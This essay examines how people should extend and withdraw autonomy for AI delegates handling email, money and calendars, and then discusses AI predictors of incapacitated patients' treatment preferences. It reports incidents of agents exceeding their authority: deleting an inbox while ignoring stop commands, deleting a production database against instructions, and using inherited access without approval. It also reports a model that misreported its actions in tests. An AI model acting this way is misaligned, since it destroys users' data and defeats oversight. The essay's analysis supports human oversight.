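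She also couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at more than 200 emails, while Goldman describes it as the entire inbox. She was watching and still couldn't prevent it, so a principal should test the stop command during a trial as well as the agent's work.

### Drift and permissions that outlive their purpose

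Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. In 242 of the incidents, the system was making and carrying out decisions largely by itself. Every kind of failure also occurred in less autonomous systems, where a person was involved at each step and could reject a wrong answer. When a more autonomous system was wrong, it had usually already acted on its answer. The databases depend heavily on what journalists report, so the numbers don't show how common any failure is.

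A trial period is particularly likely to miss three of the 12 kinds because they develop over time: people come to depend on the system, its behaviour drifts, or its permissions spread. In 56 incidents, the system's behaviour drifted from its role or from what its user currently wanted. For example, a Claude agent ran a vending business in an office for three weeks. Customers kept persuading it to lower its prices and give things away, and it ended up charging nothing, buying a live fish and going broke. Someone checking a single day's decisions might have considered each discount reasonable. To notice drift, a reviewer has to compare this week's decisions with those of a month ago, or with the original instructions.

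In another 44 incidents, permission a person had given for one purpose came to cover others. In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon assigned a bug to the company's Kiro agent, which inherited the engineer's access to the system. With that access, it deleted and rebuilt part of the system without the required approval from two people, and a service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

A personal delegate could cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. Suppose its principal gives it access to her bank account before a vacation so that it can pay one invoice, and forgets to withdraw the access when she gets home. Six months later she asks it to "sort out" a dispute with her landlord, and it pays him. She never thought about the permission again because nothing had gone wrong in between. Wang and colleagues consider a long period without incidents a weak safeguard partly for this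 reason, and partly because people who have seen no problems become less attentive. Setting each permission to expire, for example on the day she returns, would deal with the problem of forgotten permissions.

### A record belongs to one version

Providers replace the models behind their products, sometimes several times a year, and a newer model can be worse at the things a principal has been checking. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond what it was authorized to do without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but doesn't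 name them. Both articles rely on the *Wall Street Journal*, and neither gives error rates.

The model had also become better at finishing complex tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI had made its models less likely to give up before a task was done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to train a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. The two aims conflict because a missing permission is also an obstacle. A delegate that can't open the principal's travel account should stop and tell her, but one trained to persist may look for another way in.

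OpenAI noticed the problem before the release, which is somewhat reassuring about its testing. But if a principal had relied on 300 clean reviews of the previous version, a product that upgraded automatically would have kept her settings even though those reviews were of a different model.

The inaccurate reports are a separate problem because many principals will review a delegate by reading its summary of the day, which is much quicker than reading 30 emails. If the summary leaves out an action, the principal will record a clean day. Principals should therefore base their reviews on records the delegate can't edit, such as the sent folder and the bank statement.

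### Extending autonomy by steps

A principal who can't collect thousands of reviews can instead reduce the possible loss from a mistake. Under the rule *L* < *cn*/3, the number of clean reviews required falls in proportion to that loss, from 3,000 for an act that could lose $2,000 to 300 for one that could lose $200.

The easiest way is to begin with acts that someone can undo. The delegate can archive emails instead of deleting them, book hotels with free cancellation, and hold each reply for an hour before sending it. For these, *L* is roughly the trouble of reversing the act, so 30 clean reviews of the same kind of act may be enough. But the principal should first check that reversal works. Wang and colleagues describe a Google agent that was clearing a project's temporary files when it deleted an entire drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. In another case, an agent exploring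 a gym's booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore her place.

Somebody also has to notice a mistake in time to reverse it. A principal who reads her email every evening can reverse a booking with 24 hours' free cancellation, but if she will be away from her email for a week, the delegate should treat the booking as final.

The next step is to let the delegate do things that can't be undone, up to a limit on the loss. Three hundred clean reviews of similar purchases would justify a limit of $200 per purchase. She also needs a limit on the total, since 200 purchases at $200 each come to $40,000. Friday's 50 short postponements were each harmless enough, so preventing some of them would have taken a limit on the number of delays, not just on the length of each one.

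These limits should work even if the delegate makes a mistake. A company founder told Replit's coding agent not to change anything, and it deleted his production database anyway. A delegate could lose or misjudge a spending limit written into its instructions, but a prepaid card with $300 on it will decline any payment that exceeds the balance, whatever the delegate does. Electric Elves let users set similar limits on decisions about time. Users could forbid their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, for example, and the planner then also avoided earlier actions that could have forced such a move.

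Limiting the harm a delegate can do with money is easier than limiting the harm a tactless email can do to a friendship, which nobody can do reliably. The principal could approximate a limit by restricting who the delegate may write to and what it may write about. She would need to keep approving drafts of any other emails.

After this the principal can stop approving acts in advance and read a sample of them afterwards. She should choose the sample at random, after the delegate has acted, so that it can't predict which messages she will read. If she reads 20 of the 200 replies from her vacation and the delegate makes serious errors 1% of the time, she has only an 18% chance of seeing one. If its error rate has jumped to 20%, she has a 99% chance. So sampling works well for detecting that a delegate has become much worse, but poorly for catching rare serious errors. She should still read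 everything in the riskiest categories, such as contracts and first messages from new contacts, and sample only the rest. AI systems can help select messages for review, as Tallinn and Ngo suggest, as long as some of the sample remains random.

The evidence for moving to sampling should include some of the delegate's unsupervised work. She could let it run alone for a day, then read everything it sent. If the results are as good as those from the approval period, she can try three days, then a week. Each trial would include conversations in which nobody corrected the delegate's earlier replies. A two-week vacation would then be a modest extension of what she had already checked.

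When she finds a serious error, how much authority she should take back from the delegate depends on what caused it. One serious error in 300 reviews raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and the number of reviews needed for a bound of 0.05% from 6,000 to about 9,500. This is a moderate setback if the error was bad luck. But if the delegate mishandled a kind of message it had never handled before, such as a legal threat, she can learn almost nothing from the other 299 replies about how it will handle the next message of that kind. She should take back that kind of message and restart its count from zero. She can let the delegate keep moving meetings unless the error could occur in any task, like losing an instruction.

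When the model is replaced, she should withdraw more of the delegate's permissions, though she can recover some of the evidence quickly. The provider could run the new version on the 300 messages she has already reviewed, without sending anything, and show her only the replies that differ in substance. If there are 15, she can check them in an evening. This would reveal whether the model had become worse at familiar work, but not how it behaves over a long conversation or whether it stays within its scope when it is blocked. She should therefore go back to approving its irreversible acts until it has worked alone for a few days. Someone who can no longer judge the drafts can't rebuild a record this way, so an automatic update should end the delegate's permission to act alone unless another person reviews the drafts for her.

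## How people grant and withdraw autonomy in practice

A principal who extended her delegate's autonomy in steps like these would let it do more as good evidence accumulated, and would take back some authority after a serious error. Her trust would then be *calibrated*, meaning it would match the delegate's reliability at each kind of task. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a paper on decision support for surgeons, credits Lee and colleagues with the point that calibration requires understanding what a system can and can't do, not just trusting it more.

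*Over-reliance* means trusting a system more than its reliability justifies, and under-reliance means trusting it less. The two can cost the same when a delegate moves meetings, if each mistake costs $20 and each question to the principal costs $2. A principal who thinks a delegate is right 95% of the time when it is right 85% of the time wastes an average of $1 per meeting, because she lets it act when it should ask. She wastes the same amount if she makes the opposite error. If the delegate handles contracts and each mistake costs $20,000, under-reliance still wastes at most the $2 question, but over-reliance on a delegate that is right 85% of the time wastes an average of almost $3,000 per contract. It is therefore most important to know whether people trust delegates too much when mistakes are expensive.

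### Why people miss rare failures

Long before AI delegates existed, psychologists studied how pilots and plant operators handed control to automation and took it back. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a person watched for faults. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm would have to monitor the process, and then asked who would notice if the alarm broke. Requiring operators to keep a written log didn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

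Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in installing a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asking the operator to check its decisions. This applies only partly to a personal delegate. The principal still knows best whether she wants to see a client, but she may be no more able to check whether the delegate found the cheapest flight than a plant operator is to check the computer's decisions.

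In a 2017 review named after Bainbridge's paper *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch judged the problems Bainbridge described still unresolved after more than three decades of research and accident investigations. In one experiment he cites, by Wickens and Kessel, people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated version.

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, operators were substantially worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently with both kinds. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, concludes that this lapse in monitoring, called complacency, appears when other tasks compete for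 attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it.

A principal who approves drafts between meetings is in a bad position to catch mistakes. She would probably do better to spend twenty minutes in the evening reading the log with nothing else open. A less reliable delegate might keep her more alert, but not enough to solve the problem. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation failed more often, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

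Planted errors might help a principal stay alert when she reviews her delegate's drafts. If she has someone mix wrong drafts in with the real ones to measure how many she notices, she also has more errors to find. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate, because operators would then stop trusting it. Telling the principal at the end of each review which errors were planted should prevent most of that loss of trust.

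People also often underestimate the reliability of automation that they know to be imperfect, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, possibly because they expect it to be flawless and so give each error too much weight. By contrast, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of errors and trust the system too much, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. If both patterns hold for delegates, a principal will trust her delegate too much until she sees a mistake, and too little for some time afterwards. For example, she might stop it from moving meetings because it sent one tactless email.

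### What coders do with an agent

Detailed records of how people extend autonomy come from Claude Code, a tool for writing software. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's researchers analysed its logs up to early 2026, when it still asked users by default to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched on automatic approval for everything in roughly 20% of them. By about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more as they gained experience, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

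Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. Newcomers check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but The Decoder interpreted the same figures less favorably, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Interruptions are also a poor measure of caught mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because the user already had enough help. People who had very poor results with the agent may have given up long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the data.

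None of this shows whether people gave the agent autonomy in line with its reliability, because the logs of ordinary users don't record how often it was wrong. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with calibrated trust, but these users know the system unusually well, and Claude itself classified which tasks had succeeded. Anthropic also argues that people generally give the agent less autonomy than it could handle. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours half the time, whereas 99.9% of turns lasted less than about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, and a 50% success rate is a weak reason to leave the agent unsupervised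 for longer.

Among agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. But an early error can spread through more steps in complex tasks, so a careful principal would supervise those tasks more closely.

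### How carefully they read before approving

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, since nearly all of the requests may deserve approval. So the company had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more other requests.

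The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people whose own files were at stake. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, the decline within a session is what Bainbridge would have predicted. A principal who noticed errors at the testers' average rate would have to count 300 clean reviews as only about 41.

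Users were far more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presented for a whole piece of work. They may often have just preferred another approach, but they must have read the plan to know that. Before a vacation, a delegate could therefore present a one-page plan for handling the supplier, the client and the calendar, instead of forty separate drafts.

People also hand over more than they seem to realise. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of the rules looked narrow, but permission to run any Python program in practice allows almost anything. An inbox rule such as "Reply to anyone in my contacts" could be similarly broad if the contacts include an ex-husband and a journalist.

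In August Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Future logs will be weaker evidence of users' trust, because a user who never opens the settings hasn't chosen them. Delegates for personal affairs will have defaults too, and many principals will keep the level of autonomy the provider chose.

### From code to personal affairs

Nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled across its customers were in software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Anthropic warns that its findings may not carry over to other fields, because people can test code and review it before release. That warning matters for delegates that answer personal email, since nobody can test a reply to a sister before it is sent.

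Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared irreversible, but Anthropic's example of one is sending an email to a customer, and sending email is the main part of an email delegate's job. The coders also let the agent run and interrupt it when necessary, which requires someone at the screen. A person on vacation can't do that, so she must either approve actions while she is away or find out afterwards what the agent did.

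Some evidence comes from outside coding, although it concerns advice more than action. Anthropic (2026) gave Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab access to aggregated data on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. The lab found that over half involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. People were most likely to bring such work when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. They set the direction themselves in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted the output instead of using it word for word. So people take serious matters to an AI system, but in a chat they still perform the last step. A delegate would perform that step for them, so the fact that people ask a chatbot about a lease is only weak evidence that they would let a delegate sign it.

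### An experiment with three levels of autonomy

A delegate that knows more about its principal can also reveal more. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, tested how this affects people's willingness to rely on one. The 450 American participants first supplied real personal information, including things they didn't want the others in the scenario to know. An agent then represented each participant in a group chat, either a work meeting with two simulated colleagues or a travel discussion with two simulated relatives.

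The researchers gave the agent all of the participant's information, only the part not marked as sensitive, or none. They also varied its autonomy. At the lowest level, the participant approved or edited every message. At the next, the agent sent most messages alone but asked the participant about any that a second model flagged as possibly revealing something sensitive. At the highest, it sent everything while the participant watched. Combining the three kinds of access with the three levels of autonomy made nine groups of 50 participants.

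Participants whose agent had none of their personal information reported privacy concern 2.07 points lower and trust 0.97 points higher than those whose agent had all of it. Withholding only the sensitive items had much of the same effect, lowering concern by 1.39 points and raising trust by 0.88 points.

The middle level of autonomy did best. Its users reported privacy concern 0.79 points lower and trust 0.49 points higher than people who approved every message, and full access to their data reduced their trust less. They also felt more in control, although they had less. Participants who could only watch reported about the same concern and trust as those who approved everything. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant approval is tiring and puts the responsibility on the user, so it doesn't feel like control.

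This is useful to designers, but less encouraging for anyone who wants people's trust to match how well the agent behaves. The same model wrote the messages at all three levels, so the agent was no more discreet when people trusted it more. Being asked at the right moments raised their trust. A provider could produce the same trust with a delegate that asks at sensible-looking moments and is careless the rest of the time.

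Zhang and colleagues also report that people at the middle level were better at recognising leaks. When the agent had full access to their data, 68% of them noticed that it had revealed something sensitive, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who only watched. With 50 people in each group, that is 34, 31 and 29 people, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. The more informative finding is that, across the three groups, more than a third of participants failed to notice the agent revealing things they had marked as sensitive a few minutes earlier.

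The safety of the middle level also depends on its detector. Among 2,250 messages, the detector raised three false alarms and missed 61 disclosures, about one in six. Participants who experienced a miss trusted the agent less, which is weak evidence that trust responds to performance, because the misses weren't randomly assigned. The study took each person 12 to 15 minutes in a simulated chat, so it can't show whether people would still read the agent's questions in the third month. The detector also looked only for sensitive information, not for promises the participant couldn't keep.

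*AI Delegates with a Dual Focus* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier pilot in which 70 people considered delegating 12 everyday tasks across 20 kinds of relationship. They were least willing to use a delegate with people close to them and more willing in social and professional dealings. The models of that time are long out of date, but this wariness comes mainly from the closeness of the relationships.

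### The people who receive the messages

People who receive a delegate's messages have a stake in how much autonomy it has, although they didn't choose it and can't adjust its settings. One reason is that they judge its messages by the reputation of the person it acts for. A client who has dealt with a supplier for ten years knows that her goods ship on the day she promises, so when an email from her says Monday, he books a crew to unload them. If her delegate wrote the email and guessed the date, he has relied on a reputation that the delegate didn't earn. Had he known that the delegate wrote it, he could have phoned the warehouse to check.

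Correspondents' privacy is at risk too. When a supplier tells a customer that he will be slow to answer because he is having surgery, he means to tell only her. But her delegate also reads the message, its provider may store it, and the delegate may later mention the surgery to a colleague to explain a delay. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could mark their own secrets as sensitive, but nobody marks the supplier's. A label on the delegate's reply would reach him after he had confided. An automatic notice that a delegate is reading the inbox, sent on first contact or before people write anything personal, would let them decide what to disclose.

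A principal has a reason not to tell recipients that an AI delegate helped write a message. Studies at the University of Kent found that people judge AI help much more harshly in personal messages than in practical tasks, even when the sender admits it. Disclosure therefore hurts the sender most in personal messages, where the recipient would most want to know. A principal who hides her delegate looks attentive, but if enough people do this, recipients may begin to doubt sincere letters as well.

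Responsibility can become unclear in the same way. In *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, Ahmed (2026) reports a complaint by Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, that companies excuse themselves by saying the algorithm did it. Someone whose delegate reveals a friend's secret can now make the same excuse to that friend. It's a poor excuse, since the person chose to let the delegate read and answer their mail.

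Disclosing that a delegate wrote a message could change what recipients think of the sender, but it should also help them check the right things. To measure whether it does, researchers could send volunteers a few weeks of realistic email, label a random half of it as written by a delegate, and put a wrong date or price in one message out of twenty. If people caught more of the errors in labelled messages without double-checking everything else, the labels would be useful. If they queried every labelled message, a delegate would save its principal time mainly by taking up other people's time.

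### Whether people tighten control after a failure

Meta safety researcher Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent worked well for weeks in a test inbox, then deleted her emails. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she confirms that the agent lost her instruction when the software condensed its context. Ahmed reports that she admitted to a "rookie mistake". She tried to withdraw the agent's authority almost immediately, sending several messages in about three minutes, but it carried on. So a person can correctly decide to take back control and still be unable to do it.

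A spectacular failure like this would make most people tighten control for a while. Small errors are harder to deal with when nobody notices them, because people can adjust their trust only in response to mistakes they see. Suppose one delegate moves 1% of meetings wrongly and another 4%, and each moves 60 in three months. If principals notice every mistake, 55% of those with the better delegate will see none in that time, compared with 9% of those with the worse one, and most people could learn the difference from experience. If they notice one mistake in seven, which is about the testers' rate, the figures are 92% and 71%. Most principals with the worse delegate would then have seen no mistakes and, on that evidence, could reasonably give it more to do.

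To find out whether trust in a delegate depends on its reliability, researchers would have to follow several thousand principals for about a year and record every change in what each delegate may do alone. Independent reviewers would also have to judge a random sample of each delegate's actions, so that the data include errors the principal missed. Providers already have records of the permission changes. The independent review is expensive and requires at least the principal's consent, because strangers would be reading private mail.

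Such a study could separate problems that need different remedies. If people tighten control after the errors they notice but miss most errors, they need better ways to review the delegate's work. If they notice errors and change nothing, they may need limits that tighten automatically. If they take every task away after one bad email and give them all back a month later, the delegate could suggest withdrawing only the kind of task that went wrong. Researchers could also give some people a slightly less reliable delegate for reversible tasks, such as holding meeting slots, and see whether they grant it less autonomy. This experiment would provide much stronger evidence than a correlation in the logs.

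The study should include people in their seventies and eighties, some with early memory problems, and follow them for longer. Someone whose memory is fading may give her delegate more to do only because she notices fewer of its errors, or withdraw its access to her bank account because she no longer recognises a payment she set up herself. Both would look like ordinary decisions about autonomy in the logs.

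## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would have chosen

Someone whose mind keeps declining will eventually be unable to adjust her delegate, and others will have to decide for her. If she has left years of messages, software could use them to predict what she would have decided. Medical ethicists have argued for more than a decade about whether a prediction may stand in for a patient's own decision, because hospitals constantly treat patients who can't decide for themselves. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked decision-making capacity when an important decision was due.

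*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a married woman of 26. Her heart stopped, and the lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on a feeding tube. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

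### Three standards for deciding on someone's behalf

An *advance directive* is a document in which a person who still has capacity says what treatment she would want, or who should decide for her, if she lost it. If S had written one that covered her situation, her doctors would normally have followed it. Without one, the next standard is *substituted judgment*, under which the surrogate chooses as the patient would have chosen, based on her values, earlier choices and remarks. If nobody knows enough about her for that, or if she never had capacity, the surrogate should act in her *best interests*, which means choosing what would benefit her most, judged by what a reasonable person in her position would want.

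Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, point out that substituted judgment combines a factual claim about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that others should now do it. Software can help only with the factual claim. Even a perfect predictor couldn't show that S's husband should follow her wishes if, for example, doing so would devastate her parents.

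Advance directives would avoid much of the guesswork, but few people write them. About one in three American adults had a directive of any kind, according to a 2017 estimate cited by Funer and Hempeler. Many directives are also too vague for the decision that eventually comes up. Decades of campaigns to encourage planning have had limited success. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Morrison and colleagues that found no evidence that advance planning made treatment more likely to match patients' goals.

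### How often families are right

Researchers test surrogates by describing a medical situation to a patient and a relative separately. The patient says what she would want, and the relative predicts her answer. In 2006 Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed these studies and found that surrogates were wrong in about a third of cases. Wilkinson and colleagues mention a study in which surrogates were right only a little more than half the time when predicting whether patients would agree to take part in research. The patient's preferences matter most when it is medically unclear which treatment is best, and in those cases, according to Earp and colleagues, surrogates do only slightly better than chance.

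Choosing the right relative, or talking to them in advance, seems to help surprisingly little. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, found that formally appointed surrogates are about as accurate as others. Earlier conversations about end-of-life care may not make surrogates much more accurate, although they do make them less likely to answer "I don't know". If so, these conversations may mainly make surrogates more confident, which would worsen their calibration.

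Relatives may be relying on their own values without realising it. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports on a study in which surrogates' values and assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment. Relatives' values can differ greatly from patients'. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 37% of patients but 52% of family members prioritised prolonging life. Patients were more likely than relatives to care about staying independent (88% against 65%) and not being a burden (75% against 59%). A daughter who assumed her mother shared her priorities would therefore tend to ask for more treatment than her mother would want.

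### Predicting from similar people

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical tool, the Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would ask a large, representative sample of the public what treatment they would want in various situations, and record facts about them such as age, sex, education and religion. They would then train a model to predict people's answers from these facts. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer and a chest infection, who can't say whether she wants intensive care. If 70% of the thousands of similar people surveyed had said they would refuse it, the model would estimate a 70% chance that she would refuse too.

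Rid and Wendler considered three ways to use such a prediction. It could simply inform the discussion between doctors and family. It could be a weak default, which doctors follow unless a surrogate objects. Or it could be a strong default, which they set aside only if there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

Many people support the use of patient preference predictors. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which Wendler and colleagues asked 1,169 people whether they would want a predictor to contribute to decisions about them if a car accident left them incapacitated. About 79% said yes and 15% said no. In a smaller study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates were in favour. Some of those who objected feared that hospitals would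 use predictions to avoid expensive treatment.

The main weakness of this predictor is that it can't identify an unusual patient. If it always recommends what 70% of similar people want, it will be wrong for the other 30%. S might have been one of them, and her age, sex and education would not have shown it.

### Training on the patient's own words

In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a Personalized Patient Preference Predictor to address this. Developers would take a language model and train it further on material by or about one patient, such as her emails, blog posts, social media posts and the treatment decisions in her medical records. While she still had capacity, she could also answer questions about hypothetical treatments or play a game that made her choose between, say, a longer life and a less painful one. After she lost capacity, relatives could add what they knew of her wishes.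 Developers could also start with a model already trained on population surveys, so that it could draw on those when there was little material about her.

Earp and colleagues suggest training the model more times on medical records than on less relevant material, such as shopping history, so that the records influence its answers more. Ideally the patient would consent in advance and exclude anything that no longer represented her, such as old social media posts. If she had not consented, a surrogate could give permission, or developers could use only what she had made public. A hospital could run the model on its own computers to keep the data private, but this wouldn't help the friends whose letters to her were in the training data.

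The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how certain she would be about each. For S, it might predict that she would probably want to continue tube feeding but would care even more about her husband and parents agreeing. A surrogate who asked only about the feeding tube would miss how much their agreement matters to her.

Earp and colleagues want the predictor to assist surrogates, and in 2026 they wrote that families and doctors should remain responsible for the decision. They would also let families choose not to use it, unless the family knew that the patient had wanted them to. In 2024 they thought the predictor would be useful even if it were only somewhat more accurate than surrogates. Critics replied that such a small gain wouldn't justify the expense or the risk to privacy. Earp and colleagues now concede that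 the strongest case for the predictor depends on a significant gain in accuracy. But they point out that for patients who have no relatives, even a predictor as fallible as the average surrogate could be a big improvement.

### What the tests have measured

The most relevant test so far used a simpler kind of machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) used survey data from 1,811 people, chosen to represent Switzerland's population, to predict whether each person would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information that is usually in medical records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. The researchers trained each model on data from four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest, repeating this until everyone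 had been in a test group.

The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' own partners. But 70.6% is only about four points above the two-thirds accuracy typical of surrogates. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, answering "yes" for everyone would have scored 65%. Since even the demographic model beat the partners, the result supports Rid and Wendler's original idea at least as much as the personalised one.

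*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4 could learn from a patient's earlier choices. The researchers simulated 605 patients using results from a real study of kidney transplants. Each simulated patient made six choices between two kidneys, which differed in how long the patient would wait, how long the kidney would work well and how long it would work poorly. GPT-4 saw some of these choices and predicted another. It was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one choice, 78.2% after three and 80.0% after five. Its stated confidence averaged about 76% after one choice and 79% after three or five, close to its actual accuracy. But the simulated patients weighed only those three features, while a real patient might refuse a kidney for another reason, such as her brother's death after a transplant.

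In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* (Nolan and colleagues, 2024), a language model recommended treatment in 50 simulated cases. Reviewers rated the recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values. These ratings are opinions about the quality of the advice, so they don't show how often the model would have chosen what a patient wanted.

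None of these three studies involved a patient who had lost capacity, and none tested the personalised model proposed by Earp and colleagues, who were still working on a prototype in 2026. Encouraged by Park and colleagues' simulations of survey respondents, they write that a medical version with "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates. But Park and colleagues' 85% is a normalized score, while the figures for surrogates are plain agreement. On plain agreement, Park and colleagues' interview-based model scored only about 69%. This can't be compared directly with accuracy on a yes-or-no treatment choice, because survey questions often have more than two possible answers, but it gives no reason to think that today's models are much more accurate than a spouse.

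Better tests will be hard to design, because nobody can ask an incapacitated patient whether a prediction was right, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed her mind. Researchers therefore test predictors on healthy people's answers to hypothetical questions, which Wilkinson and colleagues warn can be circular. People are often bad at imagining what they would want when seriously ill, so a model that predicted their answers perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. End-of-life preferences can also change unpredictably, as they did for about 30% of patients in a systematic review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

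Earp and colleagues suggest following people who are likely to lose capacity soon. Researchers would ask for their preferences shortly beforehand, have the model predict those preferences from older data, and ask the patients again if they recovered. This would be slow and expensive, but it would test the predictor in conditions much closer to those in which families would use it. Researchers could also ask relatives to predict the same preferences.

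### Why a correct prediction is still not a choice

Even if researchers solved these problems and the predictor was nearly always right, Funer and Hempeler would still rank its predictions below an advance directive. They quote the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who argued that a directive is more than evidence of what someone would want. When a woman signs a refusal of resuscitation, she exercises her right to decide and authorises others to act on her decision. They would not have that authority if a model had only predicted, even correctly, that she would have signed.

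Earp and colleagues agree that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than satisfying her preferences, and they would use predictions only when she had left no clear instruction. They could add that a relative's guess isn't the patient's choice either, and doctors already rely on such guesses. This is a good reply when a doctor would otherwise turn to whichever relative was available. It is weaker if the patient appointed her daughter to decide, because a more accurate prediction doesn't cancel that choice.

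The objection therefore still holds, but it limits the predictor's authority without making it useless. A patient could also avoid much of the problem in advance. Some commentators on Earp and colleagues' proposal suggested using the model to draft an advance directive while the person still has capacity. She could then correct the model's mistakes and sign the directive, which would make the prediction her own choice.

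### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A predictor might also be right for reasons the patient never had. For example, it might correctly predict that a retired engineer would refuse a ventilator, but base that prediction only on the fact that most retired engineers would. Some philosophers think this fails to respect him, even though he gets the treatment he would have wanted, because a decision made for him should rest on his own reasons. The personalised predictor was meant to answer this objection. But a language model trained on one person's writing can still rely on what it learned from other people's writing, much as Suchecki and Florès's models gave the typical answer for a person's profile.

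Earp and colleagues reply that knowing whether Grandpa would want treatment in a coma is useful even if nobody knows why, and that the model could offer reasons for people to check. For example, its output might include a claim that John emailed Jack in June 1990 to say he never wanted to live unable to communicate, as Jack's father did after a stroke. A family can look for that email and decide how seriously he meant it, but they can't tell whether it influenced the prediction. Researchers could test this by replacing the patient's emails with a stranger's and seeing whether the prediction changes.

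In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead defend using predictors to help decide what is in a patient's best interests. Evidence that isn't specific to the patient is less of a problem for this use, because the best-interests standard already considers what a reasonable person would want. But those who use a predictor this way can no longer claim that it represents the patient's own choice.

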